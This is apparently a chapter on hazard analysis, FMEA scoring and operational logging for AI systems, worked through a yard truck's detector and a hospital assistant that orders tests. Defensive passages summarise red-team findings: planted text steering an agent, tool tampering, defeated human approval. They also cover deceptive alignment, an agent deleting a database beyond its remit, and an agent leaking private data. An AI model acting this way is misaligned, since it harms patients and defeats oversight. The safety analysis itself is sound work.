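Khlaaf and colleagues carried out one of the earlier hazard analyses of a language model while OpenAI was preparing to offer Codex to outside users. They reversed the usual order by testing what the model could do before analysing its hazards. They did this because analysts normally rely on knowing how similar systems fail, and nobody yet knew how systems like Codex fail. The model handled two or three interdependent variables, had difficulty with four or more, and did badly on programs that had to run several processes at once.

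They then listed hazards under headings such as applications, system design and law, and rated each one's severity from catastrophic to minor and its likelihood from frequent to improbable. In one row, a hostile group uses Codex to help build a weapons system. The team rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. Khlaaf and colleagues expected the risk to grow as the model improved. A committee that copies the row therefore needs to repeat the capability test first. In another, Codex writes code that disadvantages some groups of people. The controls reduced this risk only from "unacceptable" to "undesirable", a level that senior managers must explicitly accept or reject.

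The hospital can follow the same sequence of steps, but it can't use the same tests. Before the first session, the test engineer could run the assistant on 200 old discharges and bring every wrong or missing order to the committee. Members would then start from this assistant's failures rather than from what they have read about language models.

Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes covers AI agents in general. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's products to find their weaknesses, began with failures it had found in the company's own agents. Other Microsoft teams reviewed the list, and the red team refined it after interviewing outside developers. Bryan and colleagues call the result a failure mode and effects analysis. It contains 27 failure modes, each classified as a safety or security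 failure and as either unique to agents or shared with other AI systems.

Each entry in the taxonomy describes a failure and gives a sample scenario, and many also list effects and the kinds of system in which the failure is likely. The taxonomy doesn't score severity, occurrence and detection for a particular product, so it is closer to the CV-HAZOP checklist than to the FMEA of a pump. A committee can use it like that checklist, by striking out the failures that can't happen in its own system. The hospital assistant is a single agent, so the committee would strike out "agent impersonation", in which a malicious agent takes the place of another. It would keep "incorrect permissions" and "loss of data provenance", in which data lose the record of where they came from.

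Microsoft revisited its taxonomy, which is unusual. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of tests on deployed agents confirmed some of the predictions, contradicted others and led the red team to add seven categories. One covers tampering with tools and tool descriptions from outside suppliers. Experienced people had compiled the original list with care, so the additions are decent evidence against treating any such list as finished. Microsoft gives frequencies only in words such as "very high", so a committee can't use them for occurrence scores.

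The red team defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. This matters for the hospital because its assistant depends on a doctor to approve everything it sends.

### Worked examples and proposals

Rismani and colleagues' 2023 analysis of a hypothetical image generator is useful to an organisation that bought its model, because the analysts also knew very little about the model itself. They learned about the surrounding system from three workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed such models. They could not find a sensible way to divide the model into parts, so they analysed the steps and filters around it instead.

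For each filter, they asked what would happen if it failed completely, worked only partly, did too much or did something unintended. These prompts closely match the guide words "no", "less", "more" and "other than". When they considered partial failure, they found that a filter might handle English but miss Arabic written in Latin letters. Their STPA also showed that the team adjusting the image model never saw the results from the output filter. However, many of their FMEA rows list user complaints as the existing control, which wouldn't work in the hospital because patients can't complain about a test they never knew they needed.

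Doshi and colleagues go further, proposing to turn the results of an STPA into rules that a separate program enforces on every tool call. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. In one scenario, every tool works correctly, but the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague.

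The analysts start with the people affected, ask what each values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value timely notice, so another loss is a late message. From these losses, the analysts derive two rules: no email may contain details that are private to someone other than its recipient, and an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. The program that enforces these rules blocks some actions, requires others, allows some without asking the user, and sends the user doubtful cases.

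They tested the rules only in a formal model, using software that searched all sequences of actions up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The result depends on every piece of private data carrying the right label, and supplying those labels is likely to be the hard part in a real office. The rules also don't stop the agent from making bad decisions. It could still move the wrong meeting, as long as it promptly notified everybody.

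Other proposals change the worksheet. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure mode to its causes, controls and observable signals. The signals would help the hospital, because a wrong letter reads as fluently as a right one and somebody has to decide in advance how to detect the error. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) sorts agent failures by whether they originate in the agent itself, outside manipulation or a faulty tool. The committee can use these categories to check the causes column quickly, since a group made up of software developers may attribute every failure to the model.

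STPA has attracted more attention for these systems than HAZOP. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* applies STPA's questions about commands to the changes that data scientists make to language models that call other programs. *From Silos to Systems* tested its procedure a little further, with three case studies and a trial by graduate students. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

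A committee that had a language model conduct the HAZOP of the hospital assistant would probably get many invalid scenarios. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios that models produced were semantically valid. The committee would also need to study the tool itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to this kind of tool and identified hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, two documents from different model versions, and a report emailed with known errors.

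### A HAZOP of the hospital assistant's tool call

Suppose the hospital's committee already has a study leader, a recorder, a ward doctor, the Clinical Safety Officer and the assistant's developer. It applies five guide words to the tool call. The last two columns of the worksheet show who the committee had to add and which record it had to request before it could complete each row.

| Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Derived safety requirement | Added seat | Added record |
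|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No: letter says the hospital has ordered a blood test, but no order exists | Order program doesn't answer | GP waits for a result that never comes | Letter goes out only after the order program returns an order number for each test | Engineer who maintains the order program | All responses the order program can give, including errors |
| More: assistant orders the same scan twice | Order program accepts the order but answers late, so the assistant tries again | Patient may have two scans and twice the radiation | Order program refuses a second order for the same item in the plan | Radiology manager | Rules for repeating a failed call |
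| Other than: assistant orders the test for another patient | Memory still holds the previous patient's number | One patient has a needless test and the other has none | Software takes the patient number from the open record, never from the model | Ward nurse | What the memory holds and when the software clears it |
| Late: assistant orders Monday's test on Tuesday | Patient leaves on Friday, but the doctor approves the letter and tests after the weekend | Nobody notices that a new drug is harming the kidneys | Doctor approves tests before the patient leaves, separately from the letter | Doctor who covers weekends | Time from plan to approval, by day of the week |
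| As well as: assistant orders the planned blood test and a scan | Old letter in the record recommends a scan | Needless radiation; another patient waits longer | Order program refuses any test that the doctor has not selected | Security specialist | Documents the assistant can read, and who can add to them |

The first two rows need to be read together because a missing reply from the order program can mean either that the order failed or that the reply is slow. An engineer who saw only the "no" row might tell the assistant to try again whenever the program does not reply, which would cause the double order under "more" if the first order had gone through. The assistant can safely try again only if the order program recognises the repeat.

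The added members know things that no test of the model would reveal. The radiology manager knows whether her staff cancel duplicate bookings or carry them out. The nurse knows how often two patients with similar names go home on the same afternoon. The weekend doctor may explain that Friday's letters usually wait until Tuesday, which makes "late" a weekly event rather than a rare fault.

Under the guide word "as well as", the security specialist asks whether somebody could deliberately put the recommendation for a scan into the record. Bryan and colleagues warn that agents can't reliably tell instructions from data, so text in any document the assistant reads might affect what it orders. The same requirement covers both a genuine old letter and an attack, so the committee doesn't need to decide which one the text is.

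To meet that requirement, the doctor would have to pick each test from a list, because the order program can't compare an order with a plan written in prose. At 20 seconds a test, this would take 20 minutes a day across the hospital. An ordinary program could then place the orders from the list, and the model would only draft the letter. This would remove the causes given for "other than" and "as well as", though late approvals and slow answers would remain. A committee that has met to discuss an AI assistant may not think of removing one of its tasks, so the study leader should raise the option.

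The doctor may miss many wrong orders even if she has to approve each one. If she reads the screen properly only half the time, and notices nine in ten wrong orders when she does, she catches 45 per cent of them. Microsoft recommends generating the approval text from the tool call rather than from the agent's description of it. If the agent describes a test as "kidney function" but the tool call contains the code for a liver test, a doctor who reads only the description will approve the wrong test, however careful she is.

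The letter needs its own safeguards because the order program does not affect its content. *LCDS* (2025) presents a system for discharge summaries that shows the source of its content and has experts review the draft, which makes checking faster. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* holds that a model's summary may change an allergy entry only if the summary is linked to the source record and a clinician signs it off. The hospital could apply the same rule to any sentence in the letter that starts or stops a drug.

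### Systems that pursue unintended ends

Critics can reasonably say that guide words such as "more" and "late" suggest only ways of doing the intended job badly, and would lead nobody to consider a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended or exceeds its authorised scope to achieve such a goal. The design intent describes ordering tests, so the members will imagine mistakes in ordering tests.

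*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) shows how an FMEA might include such a failure. In its example row, the component is the training meant to make a system follow human wishes, and the failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which the system only appears to follow them. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. The row is a fair reason to fund research, but the hospital's committee could do little with it because the cause lies in the supplier's training. Good test results would also be weaker evidence than usual, because a deceptively aligned system could produce them too.

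A committee can examine what a system is able to do without knowing why it might do it. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent whose job is to add entries to a database. When storage runs short, the agent deletes all the existing entries to make room. Hardly anyone would have predicted that reasoning, but a committee that applied the guide word "more" to the agent's permissions would have asked why an account meant only to add entries could also delete them. In the hospital, the order program blocks an unplanned scan whether the model misread a letter, followed planted text or had some aim of its own. Doshi and colleagues want the rules enforced outside the agent, so that they hold even if the agent does not follow them.

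Limits on quantity work the same way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) predicts that actions with the wrong timing or duration will be especially difficult, because AI systems and the people controlling them can act at very different speeds. The hospital's assistant could place a day's 60 orders before a doctor had finished reading the first. A limit of five orders per patient, after which the order program stops and calls someone, would contain the damage whatever the cause.

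This reply is convincing for an assistant with one narrow tool, but less so as the tools become broader or more numerous. Two tools that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as when the calendar agent read a private event and then sent an email, so a committee has to examine combinations. It can examine the 6 ordered pairs of three tools in an afternoon, but 20 tools make 380 pairs, and some harmful sequences will involve more than two tools. Restricting actions also does little to prevent harm from text, because a GP may believe a persuasive but wrong letter and act on it.

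The boundary can also go out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". A hospital could not check this continuously, but it could block a new version of the model from placing orders until the test engineer has rerun the 200 old discharges and the committee has reviewed the permissions.

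A tool that runs any code the model writes is much harder to examine. It appears as one line in a list of tools, but it may be able to do anything its computer can do, so the committee has no list of intended actions to which it can apply the guide word "as well as". Confining the code to a computer with no connection to patient records or the order program gives the committee a boundary it can examine. If the supplier won't accept this restriction, the recorder should write "not examined" against the node, and the hospital should leave the tool switched off.

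## Scoring and ranking failure modes

The finished worksheets may list several hundred failure modes when the committee has enough money to act on only a few dozen. FMEA teams usually choose among them by severity, occurrence and detection scores. For a pump, members can look up failure records and agree on what an alarm would detect, but for a learned component they tend to guess unless the study leader has set rules for where each score comes from. Even on familiar hospital work, the two teams in Shebl's study scored the same failures very differently.

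### Severity

Severity should describe what happens to people, whatever the size of the model's error. The yard truck's detector makes the same error whether it misses a mechanic in the lane or one behind a fence, but only the mechanic in the lane can die from it. In the HAZOP, a bounding box that stopped at a man's waist led to an impact at 2.7 m/s, although the mistake looks trivial on the developers' screen.

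The committee should probably give both rows a severity score of 10, because a loaded truck can crush a person at either 2.7 m/s or 5 m/s. Someone may suggest a lower score for the slower impact because it has less than a third of the energy (2.7² ÷ 5² = 0.29).

Retraining the detector can only make misses rarer, which belongs in the occurrence score. It doesn't reduce severity, because a missed person is in just as much danger as before. Severity falls when somebody changes what the truck does, for example by limiting its speed so that it would nudge a person rather than run them over.

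### Occurrence: what a clean test proves

The occurrence score should come from tests or from records of the system in use. Suppose the developers test the truck's detector on the 3,000 encounters that its design intent calls for, and it misses nobody. If it truly misses a fraction *p* of people, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^3000. The upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

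(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the detector misses no more than about 1 person in 1,000. For other test sizes, if the detector misses no one, dividing 3 by the number of encounters gives approximately the upper bound on the miss rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't show that.

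At 200 pedestrians a day, or 73,000 a year, an upper bound of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters still allows 73 misses a year. To lower that to one a year, the developers would have to show a rate below 1 in 73,000. This takes about 219,000 encounters (3 × 73,000) without a miss, or three years at 200 a day. A busier yard would collect encounters faster but need proportionally more of them, so it would also take three years.

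If the detector misses one person in 3,000, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the developers need about 4,700 encounters in total, with no further miss, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Discarding the failed test and starting again with the same model gives the detector another chance to pass by luck. A detector that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt and a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

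The committee also needs a scale that turns rates into scores. An invented one for the truck could look like this:

| Occurrence score | Upper bound on the miss rate | Most misses a year | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 1 in 10 | No useful limit | None |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 7,300 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 | 730 | 300 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 30,000 |

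The scale has no score of 1 because no test can show that a learned component never fails. The hypothetical detector missed 10 of 1,800 people by day, which gives an upper bound of 0.9 per cent on its miss rate and a score of 6. At night it missed 30 of 200, which gives an upper bound of about 20 per cent and a score of 10. A single row for all 2,000 people would score 8, which is too high for the day shift and too low for the night shift.

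On this scale, a detector tested on 100 people without a miss scores 8, even if it is excellent. A developer could reasonably object to this, but the score seems right for a failure that can kill, because the committee cannot tell from so short a test whether the detector is excellent or misses 2 people in 100. For unnecessary stops, the observed rate is good enough.

### When the encounters are not independent

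The 3,000 encounters might involve 20 mechanics who each walked past the trucks 150 times. If the detector tends to either recognise or miss a given person every time, perhaps because of their clothes, the test contains only 20 independent results. Twenty results without a miss give an upper bound of 14 per cent on the proportion of people the detector misses. It could consistently miss one in seven visiting drivers and still have passed.

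*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works through several assessments in which the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. The doubt makes almost no difference to what the assessor can claim in some of them, but too large a difference to ignore in others. The paper also finds that a system with no failures can inspire less confidence than one with a few.

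*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds a similar effect for a classifier that monitors a driverless car. The paper calculates the least confidence an assessor could justify that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. When the assessor has some doubt about independence, that confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, then falls towards zero. This happens because conditions can persist, so a very long clean run may mean that the classifier is reliable or that the car has been driving in easy conditions all along.

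This is the worst case among all the beliefs that fit the assessor's evidence. A committee has good reason to be less pessimistic if it can show that its test covered wet and dry nights with many different people, but not if it can only show a large number of encounters.

Conditions left out of the test can distort the estimate more than clustering does. Suppose the truck's detector works perfectly on dry nights but misses one person in ten on wet ones. If the yard has 40 wet nights a year, with 50 encounters on each, the detector misses 200 people a year. A 15-day test in a dry June could still produce 3,000 encounters without a miss and an upper bound of 73 misses a year, which would be valid only if the yard stayed dry all year.

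The count must also restart when the developers change the model. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings, and they count a new decision threshold as such an update. If the truck's developers retrain every three months, each version meets about 18,000 people. Even if a version missed no one, the upper bound would be about 12 misses a year, so this fleet could never demonstrate a rate of one miss a year from its own operation alone. The developers could retrain less often, or argue from evidence about earlier versions, which requires showing that the new version is no worse anywhere.

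A missed person and an unnecessary stop need separate rows with separate scores, which the committee can't assign from a log that contains only "detector error". Salako and Muhammad give an extreme example in which an assessor accepts a classifier after about 900 billion clean classifications and the classifier then fails once. If the assessor lumps misses and false alarms together, about ten billion more clean classifications restore the lost confidence. If the assessor treats them as separate failures, it takes about ten trillion, and with weaker prior evidence about the classifier, no number is enough. The classifier's target is roughly one failure in nine billion, so the figures have little bearing on a freight yard. But the example shows that an assessor who ignored the type of failure, perhaps thinking this was cautious, would have trusted the classifier much too soon.

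### From misses to collisions

A perception component's miss rate does not measure how often its misses cause accidents. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case for perception components, and its main claim is about the probability that the vehicle crashes because one component misperceived something. The claim assumes that everything else works as designed, but the analyst can instead allow for a known failure rate in, for example, the camera.

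The committee might estimate that one in 20 of the people the truck fails to detect will also fail to notice the truck and step aside. Seventy-three misses a year would then mean three or four collisions. This figure is more useful to a site manager than the miss rate, but the 1 in 20 needs evidence as well, and people who come to trust the trucks may stop looking. If the committee uses the estimate here, also allowing for people stepping aside in the detection score would count the same safeguard twice.

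### Detection

For a learned component, "detection" can mean the chance that tests reveal a weakness before release, or the chance that something catches a particular error in the yard before the truck hits anyone. The committee should write which one it means at the top of the detection column. Car makers score the tests in their ordinary design FMEA and monitoring during use in a supplement called FMEA-MSR. For the truck's missed pedestrians, monitoring in the yard matters more.

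The detector's own confidence score is weak evidence that anyone will catch an error. Suppose the developers review the 30 people the detector missed at night and find that it gave no report for 24 of them and a report scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 for the other 6. If the truck slowed down for every report that weak, it would respond to at most 6 of the 30. Slowing down for weak reports also wouldn't help when the detector mistakes a coat on a fence for a person and scores it 0.95.

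A second sensor is more promising, but the committee has to test it on the people the first one misses. Suppose a lidar misses 20 of the 200 people in the night test, or 10 per cent. If its errors were independent of the camera's, both sensors would miss 3 people (200 × 0.15 × 0.10). The test engineer checks the 30 encounters in which the camera failed and finds that the lidar also failed in 12, perhaps because rain affected both. The pair therefore misses 12 people, four times as many as if the errors were independent. The detection score should be based on those 12 failures in 30, not the lidar's overall failure rate of 10 per cent.

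Human reviewers deserve the same scrutiny as sensors. In the hospital assistant example, the doctor who approved the orders missed more than half of the wrong ones, although a doctor's approval looks like a strong safeguard.

### FMEA for classifiers

An FMEA team can list a classifier's failure modes as every way it could mistake one category for another. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes CFMEA, a method of this kind by Salay and others that adapts FMEA to classification and identifies failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of driverless cars.

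The severity of a misclassification depends on which class is mistaken for which. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses FMEA to rank misread traffic signs, and gives the example of a car that reads a 60 km/h limit as 120 and speeds up dangerously. The opposite mistake makes the car slow down, which is only a nuisance unless the road is a busy motorway, where it is a hazard. An accuracy figure counts both mistakes equally. The remedy named in the paper's title is a weighted vote among several versions of the recogniser, which will help to the extent that the versions make different mistakes.

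A classifier for 43 kinds of sign, like the one Hawkins and colleagues describe, can make 1,806 different mistakes (43 × 42). The committee should not score them one by one. Members can group them by what the car would do, such as fail to stop or brake for no reason, and give each group one severity score. The test engineer then adds up how often the classifier makes any mistake in the group. Large groups need care because a common, harmless mistake can hide a rare, deadly one.

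In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) start from a shorter list of seven failure modes, taken from the 2019 handbook of the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA. A function can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Campean and colleagues apply these modes to a cruise control that follows traffic signs. They argue that "degraded" and "excessive" don't make sense when the output is a category, because a wrong category is simply wrong, and they file such errors under "partial". They also add "early", partly because different teams would otherwise file the same early signal under different headings.

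Describing an output of 120 instead of 60 as a "partial" function is awkward, and a committee that did so might well underrate the failure. Distinguishing categories from quantities is more useful. The truck's detector produces both, because a person's presence is a category and their distance is a quantity. "Excessive" therefore does apply to the detector, for example when it reports a person 6 m away as being 12 m away.

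*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) shows what an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector might contain. Each row links a class of error to a weakness in the model, the cause of that weakness, and the measures against it during design and during operation, which have separate columns. In the row for incorrect classification by a model that generalises poorly, the design measure is balanced training data and the entry for operation is "N/A". A committee would have to give that row the worst detection score for the yard, however well the developers had balanced their data. The paper also recommends working backwards from failures found in validation, which catches errors that nobody thought to list.

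### Scores from automated radiotherapy planning

The fullest published scores are for the Radiation Planning Assistant, a hospital tool that designs the four radiation beams from a cervical cancer patient's scan and a doctor's prescription. They appear in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), by Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, whose own group built the tool. Three physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the work into 30 steps. The physicists then found 68 failure modes with 113 causes and scored each cause by consensus, using scales from TG-100.

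They scored everything twice, with and without a set of extra checks. Some checks repeat a step by another method, some compare a result with its expected range, and others prompt staff to look at particular items. With the checks, the average risk priority number fell from 91 to 68, and the number of causes scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7.

| Failure mode | Cause | Without extra checks | With extra checks |
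|---|---|---|---|
| Program misplaces the isocentre, the point where the beams meet | Other markers on the scan | 504 | 315 |
| Program misplaces the jaws, which limit the beam | Algorithm error | 420 | 280 |
| Program misplaces the metal leaves that shape the beam | Algorithm error | 420 | 280 |
| Physician does not review the whole plan | Human error | 300 | 300 |
| Program misplaces the isocentre | Algorithm error | 288 | 144 |
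| Scan's field of view is too small | Human error | 280 | 240 |
| Physician leaves the default prescription unchanged | Human error | 252 | 252 |

The improvement is an estimate based on the team's consensus that a very effective check would miss 20 per cent of the failures that used to go unnoticed, a moderately effective one 50 per cent and a somewhat effective one 80 per cent. Nobody planted errors in plans to see how many the checks caught. The group that built the program also scored it, and two companies whose software it uses paid for part of the work. The ranking is probably more trustworthy than the size of the improvement.

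In the top row, the safeguard shares a weakness with the method it checks. The program finds the isocentre from three small markers on the patient's skin, which appear as bright spots on the scan. Its main method looks for bright objects near the surface of the body, and its second method looks for bright objects that form a triangle. A stray wire is also bright, so it can mislead both. The extra checks therefore halved the risk priority number for an ordinary algorithm error but lowered the one for stray markers by only 189 points, leaving it at the top of the list.

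For some algorithm errors, the team had test results from about 500 scans. An error that occurred twice received an occurrence score of 6, meaning a rate below 0.5 per cent. Most of the listed failures never occurred in the tests, so the team estimated their scores from experience. One of these, the program setting a prescription different from the physician's, was scored 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detection, giving a product of 50. But with no occurrences in 500 scans, the upper bound on its rate is 0.6 per cent, just too high for an occurrence score of 6. Based on the tests alone, this failure would score at least 7 for occurrence, and the product would be at least 350, higher than any in the final ranking.

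The team's estimate may still be reasonable, because a programmer can read the code that copies a prescription and check that it is correct. A learned component can't be checked this way. Kisling and colleagues' program may not contain one, since it outlines the pelvic bones by stretching previously outlined scans to fit the new patient. A committee that used the table for a trained network could copy the failure modes, but it would need tests to justify the low occurrence scores.

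*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* summarises two related analyses. Wexler and colleagues compared manual and automated ways of setting up a planning system and found the automated way safer. Nealon and colleagues had participants look for errors and then reduce the risks by changing the program's interface, the checks and the training. Changing the interface can make an error less frequent, which extra checks cannot do. Forgetting to change the default prescription kept its score of 252 because no special check covers it, but this error could not occur if the default were removed from the screen.

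### What is wrong with the risk priority number

Multiplying the three scores treats them as quantities, but they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the truck's occurrence scale, each two-point step represents a tenfold increase in the miss rate. Yet going from 2 to 4 doubles the risk priority number, while going from 6 to 8 raises it by only a third.

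Quite different failures can also end up with the same number. The three scores have 1,000 possible combinations but only 120 different products. The product 60, for example, comes from 24 of the combinations. Suppose one row of the truck's worksheet describes a rare collision that could kill, which a second sensor usually prevents, and another describes unnecessary stops:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
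|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck hits a person | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Truck stops for a coat | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

Few people in the yard would call these equally urgent. A fixed limit makes matters worse, because if the company acts on every row above 100, a tired committee can avoid a week's work by changing a score from 5 to 4. VDA suggests that the interested parties agree beforehand what level of risk is acceptable for the project, which at least makes it harder to move the limit after scoring.

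The risk priority number is quick to use, familiar in car and hospital companies, and usually puts very bad rows above very mild ones. Using it for a first sort of 300 rows does little harm, provided that somebody then reads every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

### Action Priority

The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook replaced the risk priority number with Action Priority. The team still gives three scores, but looks the combination up in a table that returns "high", "medium" or "low". For a high rating, the team must improve the controls or record why the existing ones are adequate. For a medium rating it should do so, and for a low one it may. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. For severity 9 and 10, it works like this:

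| Occurrence | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
| 2–3 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

This removes the multiplication, and with it the false precision of a number like 288. It doesn't separate the truck's two rows, however, because both are rated low. Applying the table to some of Kisling and colleagues' final scores shows more clearly what changes. Their scales differ from the handbook's, so the ratings are only an illustration.

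| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician does not review the whole plan | 10 | 3 | 10 | 300 | High |
| Scan's field of view is too small | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 | Medium |
| Program misplaces the isocentre through algorithm error | 9 | 4 | 4 | 144 | High |
| Program corrupts the plan document | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |
| Staff enter the wrong name or ID | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | Low |

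The misplaced isocentre now ranks above the small field of view, which is an improvement because a misplaced isocentre has the worse effect. But a wrong name or ID ranks low, even though it could severely harm a patient and almost nobody would notice it in time. An occurrence score of 1 overrides everything else in the table, and a committee can assign that score without doing any tests.

Action Priority still depends on an occurrence score, which is its most serious remaining problem for a learned component. The handbook's standard occurrence table for designs relies largely on experience with similar designs and on preventive measures, and a newly trained model has little of either. The boundaries between priority levels are also abrupt. With a severity of 10 and a detection score of 3, a row is low priority if its occurrence score is 3 and high priority if it is 4. On the truck's scale,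 such a row needs 30,000 clean encounters to be low and is high with 3,000. Action Priority also doesn't account for a weakness shared by two safeguards, or for poor performance on the night shift that is hidden in a score for the whole year. VDA complained in 2025 that the latest FMEA has limitations for software, and the complaint carries some weight because VDA helped write the handbook.

If a learned component's failure has a severity of 9 or 10, the recorder enters an occurrence score below 4 only when the row also gives the number of encounters without that failure, the model version and the test conditions. Without that evidence, the failure stays high in the ranking unless the committee has an almost perfect safeguard against it.

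This makes nearly every dangerous row high, so the scores no longer help the committee choose between them. It can instead compare how many people the detector would miss. If the fleet's encounters are split between day and night as in the test data, about 180 of the 200 people it meets each day appear in daylight and 20 at night. The detector misses roughly one of the 180 and three of the 20. Better lighting or a night-time ban on walking in the lanes could therefore prevent up to three misses a day, while a perfect daytime detector would prevent about one.

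## What the system must log in operation

The occurrence scores, safeguards and operating limits in the yard truck's worksheet are predictions, most of them based on a few weeks of tests. The committee can check them once the trucks are working, but only if the trucks record the right data. Software engineers tend to log what helps them repair software, such as error codes and processor temperature, and neither would reveal that a lamp has failed over one of the lanes. The committee should therefore decide, for each row of the worksheet, what log entry would show that the row is wrong.

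| Assumption in the worksheet | What to log | Entry that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Controller brakes until the truck has stopped | Brake command and speed, ten times a second | Brakes release at 2 m/s |
| Speed limit of 4.3 m/s at night | Speed; limit in force | 4.8 m/s at 11 p.m. |
| At least 20 lux at ground level | Light reading in each lane | 12 lux while a truck is moving |
| Supervisor checks the whole lane before pressing "resume" | Time of the notice, views opened, time of the command | "Resume" two seconds after the notice, with no view opened |
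| At most one unnecessary stop per truck per shift | Every stop, with a reviewer's verdict | Three stops for the same coat |
| Fleet meets 200 pedestrians a day | Count of people in the lanes that does not depend on the detector | 350 a day |
| Detector reports 999 of every 1,000 people properly | Encounters that the detector did not select | More misses than the limit allows |

Some rows have no obvious field to log. For example, one estimate assumed that 19 in 20 of the people the truck fails to detect will notice it and step aside, but no sensor records whether a person noticed the truck. A reviewer could estimate the figure from video of near misses. If nobody can name an observation that would show a safeguard failing, the committee should give that safeguard no credit in the detection score.

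### The fields for one encounter

Suppose a truck stops for a mechanic one night. The log could hold this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 22:14:07.3 |
| Model and configuration | Model 14; threshold 0.5; brake software 3.2; limit 4.3 m/s |
| Input | Reference to the camera clip; 31 lux |
| Output | One person at 11.8 m |
| Confidence | 0.62; another report at 0.34, which the filter discarded |
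| Safeguard triggered | Brakes on at 22:14:07.8 |
| Human override | Supervisor pressed "resume" at 22:15:02 |
| Outcome | Truck stopped 6 m from a standing man; reviewer confirmed a real person |

The draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025), lists similar components: a timestamp, the source of the entry, the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Under the draft, the risk assessment determines which events to log.

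Reports that the filter discards are worth logging. In the night test, the detector missed 30 people, six of whom it could have caught with a lower threshold. A log that starts after the filter would not distinguish those six from the other 24.

The camera and the brake controller also need synchronised clocks. If the clocks differ by 0.2 seconds, an investigator will misplace a truck moving at 5 m/s by a metre, and may blame the brakes when the actual fault was late detection. The ISO/IEC draft requires the documentation to justify the timestamps' accuracy and precision.

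The configuration matters as much as the model version, because somebody can change the threshold without changing the model. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends recording a unique identifier for each training run and data set, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour to the data behind it. The truck should save the images as the detector received them, after any brightening or resizing, so that the developers can rerun them and check that they get the same output.

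The outcome of an encounter is usually reported later, by somebody else. A reviewer may decide the next morning that a stop was unnecessary, or a mechanic may report a near miss after the weekend. Each encounter therefore needs a number that links its log entries. The supervisor's manual stops are worth reviewing first, because when she stops a truck that was still moving, she may have seen someone the detector missed.

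### Extra fields for an agent

The hospital assistant that drafts discharge letters and orders tests must log the same fields, along with its instructions, tool calls, permissions and approvals.

| Field | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Doctor's request; version of the standing instructions | Patient whom the standing instructions do not cover |
| Material read | Identifier and version of each document and memory note | Old letter that recommended a scan |
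| Tool call | Exact call, attempt number, order program's reply | Second order for the same scan |
| Permissions | Tests the account could order at that moment | Account with wider access than its job needs |
| Approval | What the screen showed, who approved it and when | Monday's test approved on Tuesday |

The logged reply must come from the order program. If the log contains only the assistant's statement that it ordered a blood test, reviewers cannot detect cases where the letter says a test will be done but nobody ordered it.

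*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. Tool information is easy to lose. If the order program starts handling repeated calls differently in March, someone investigating a double scan from February needs the old description.

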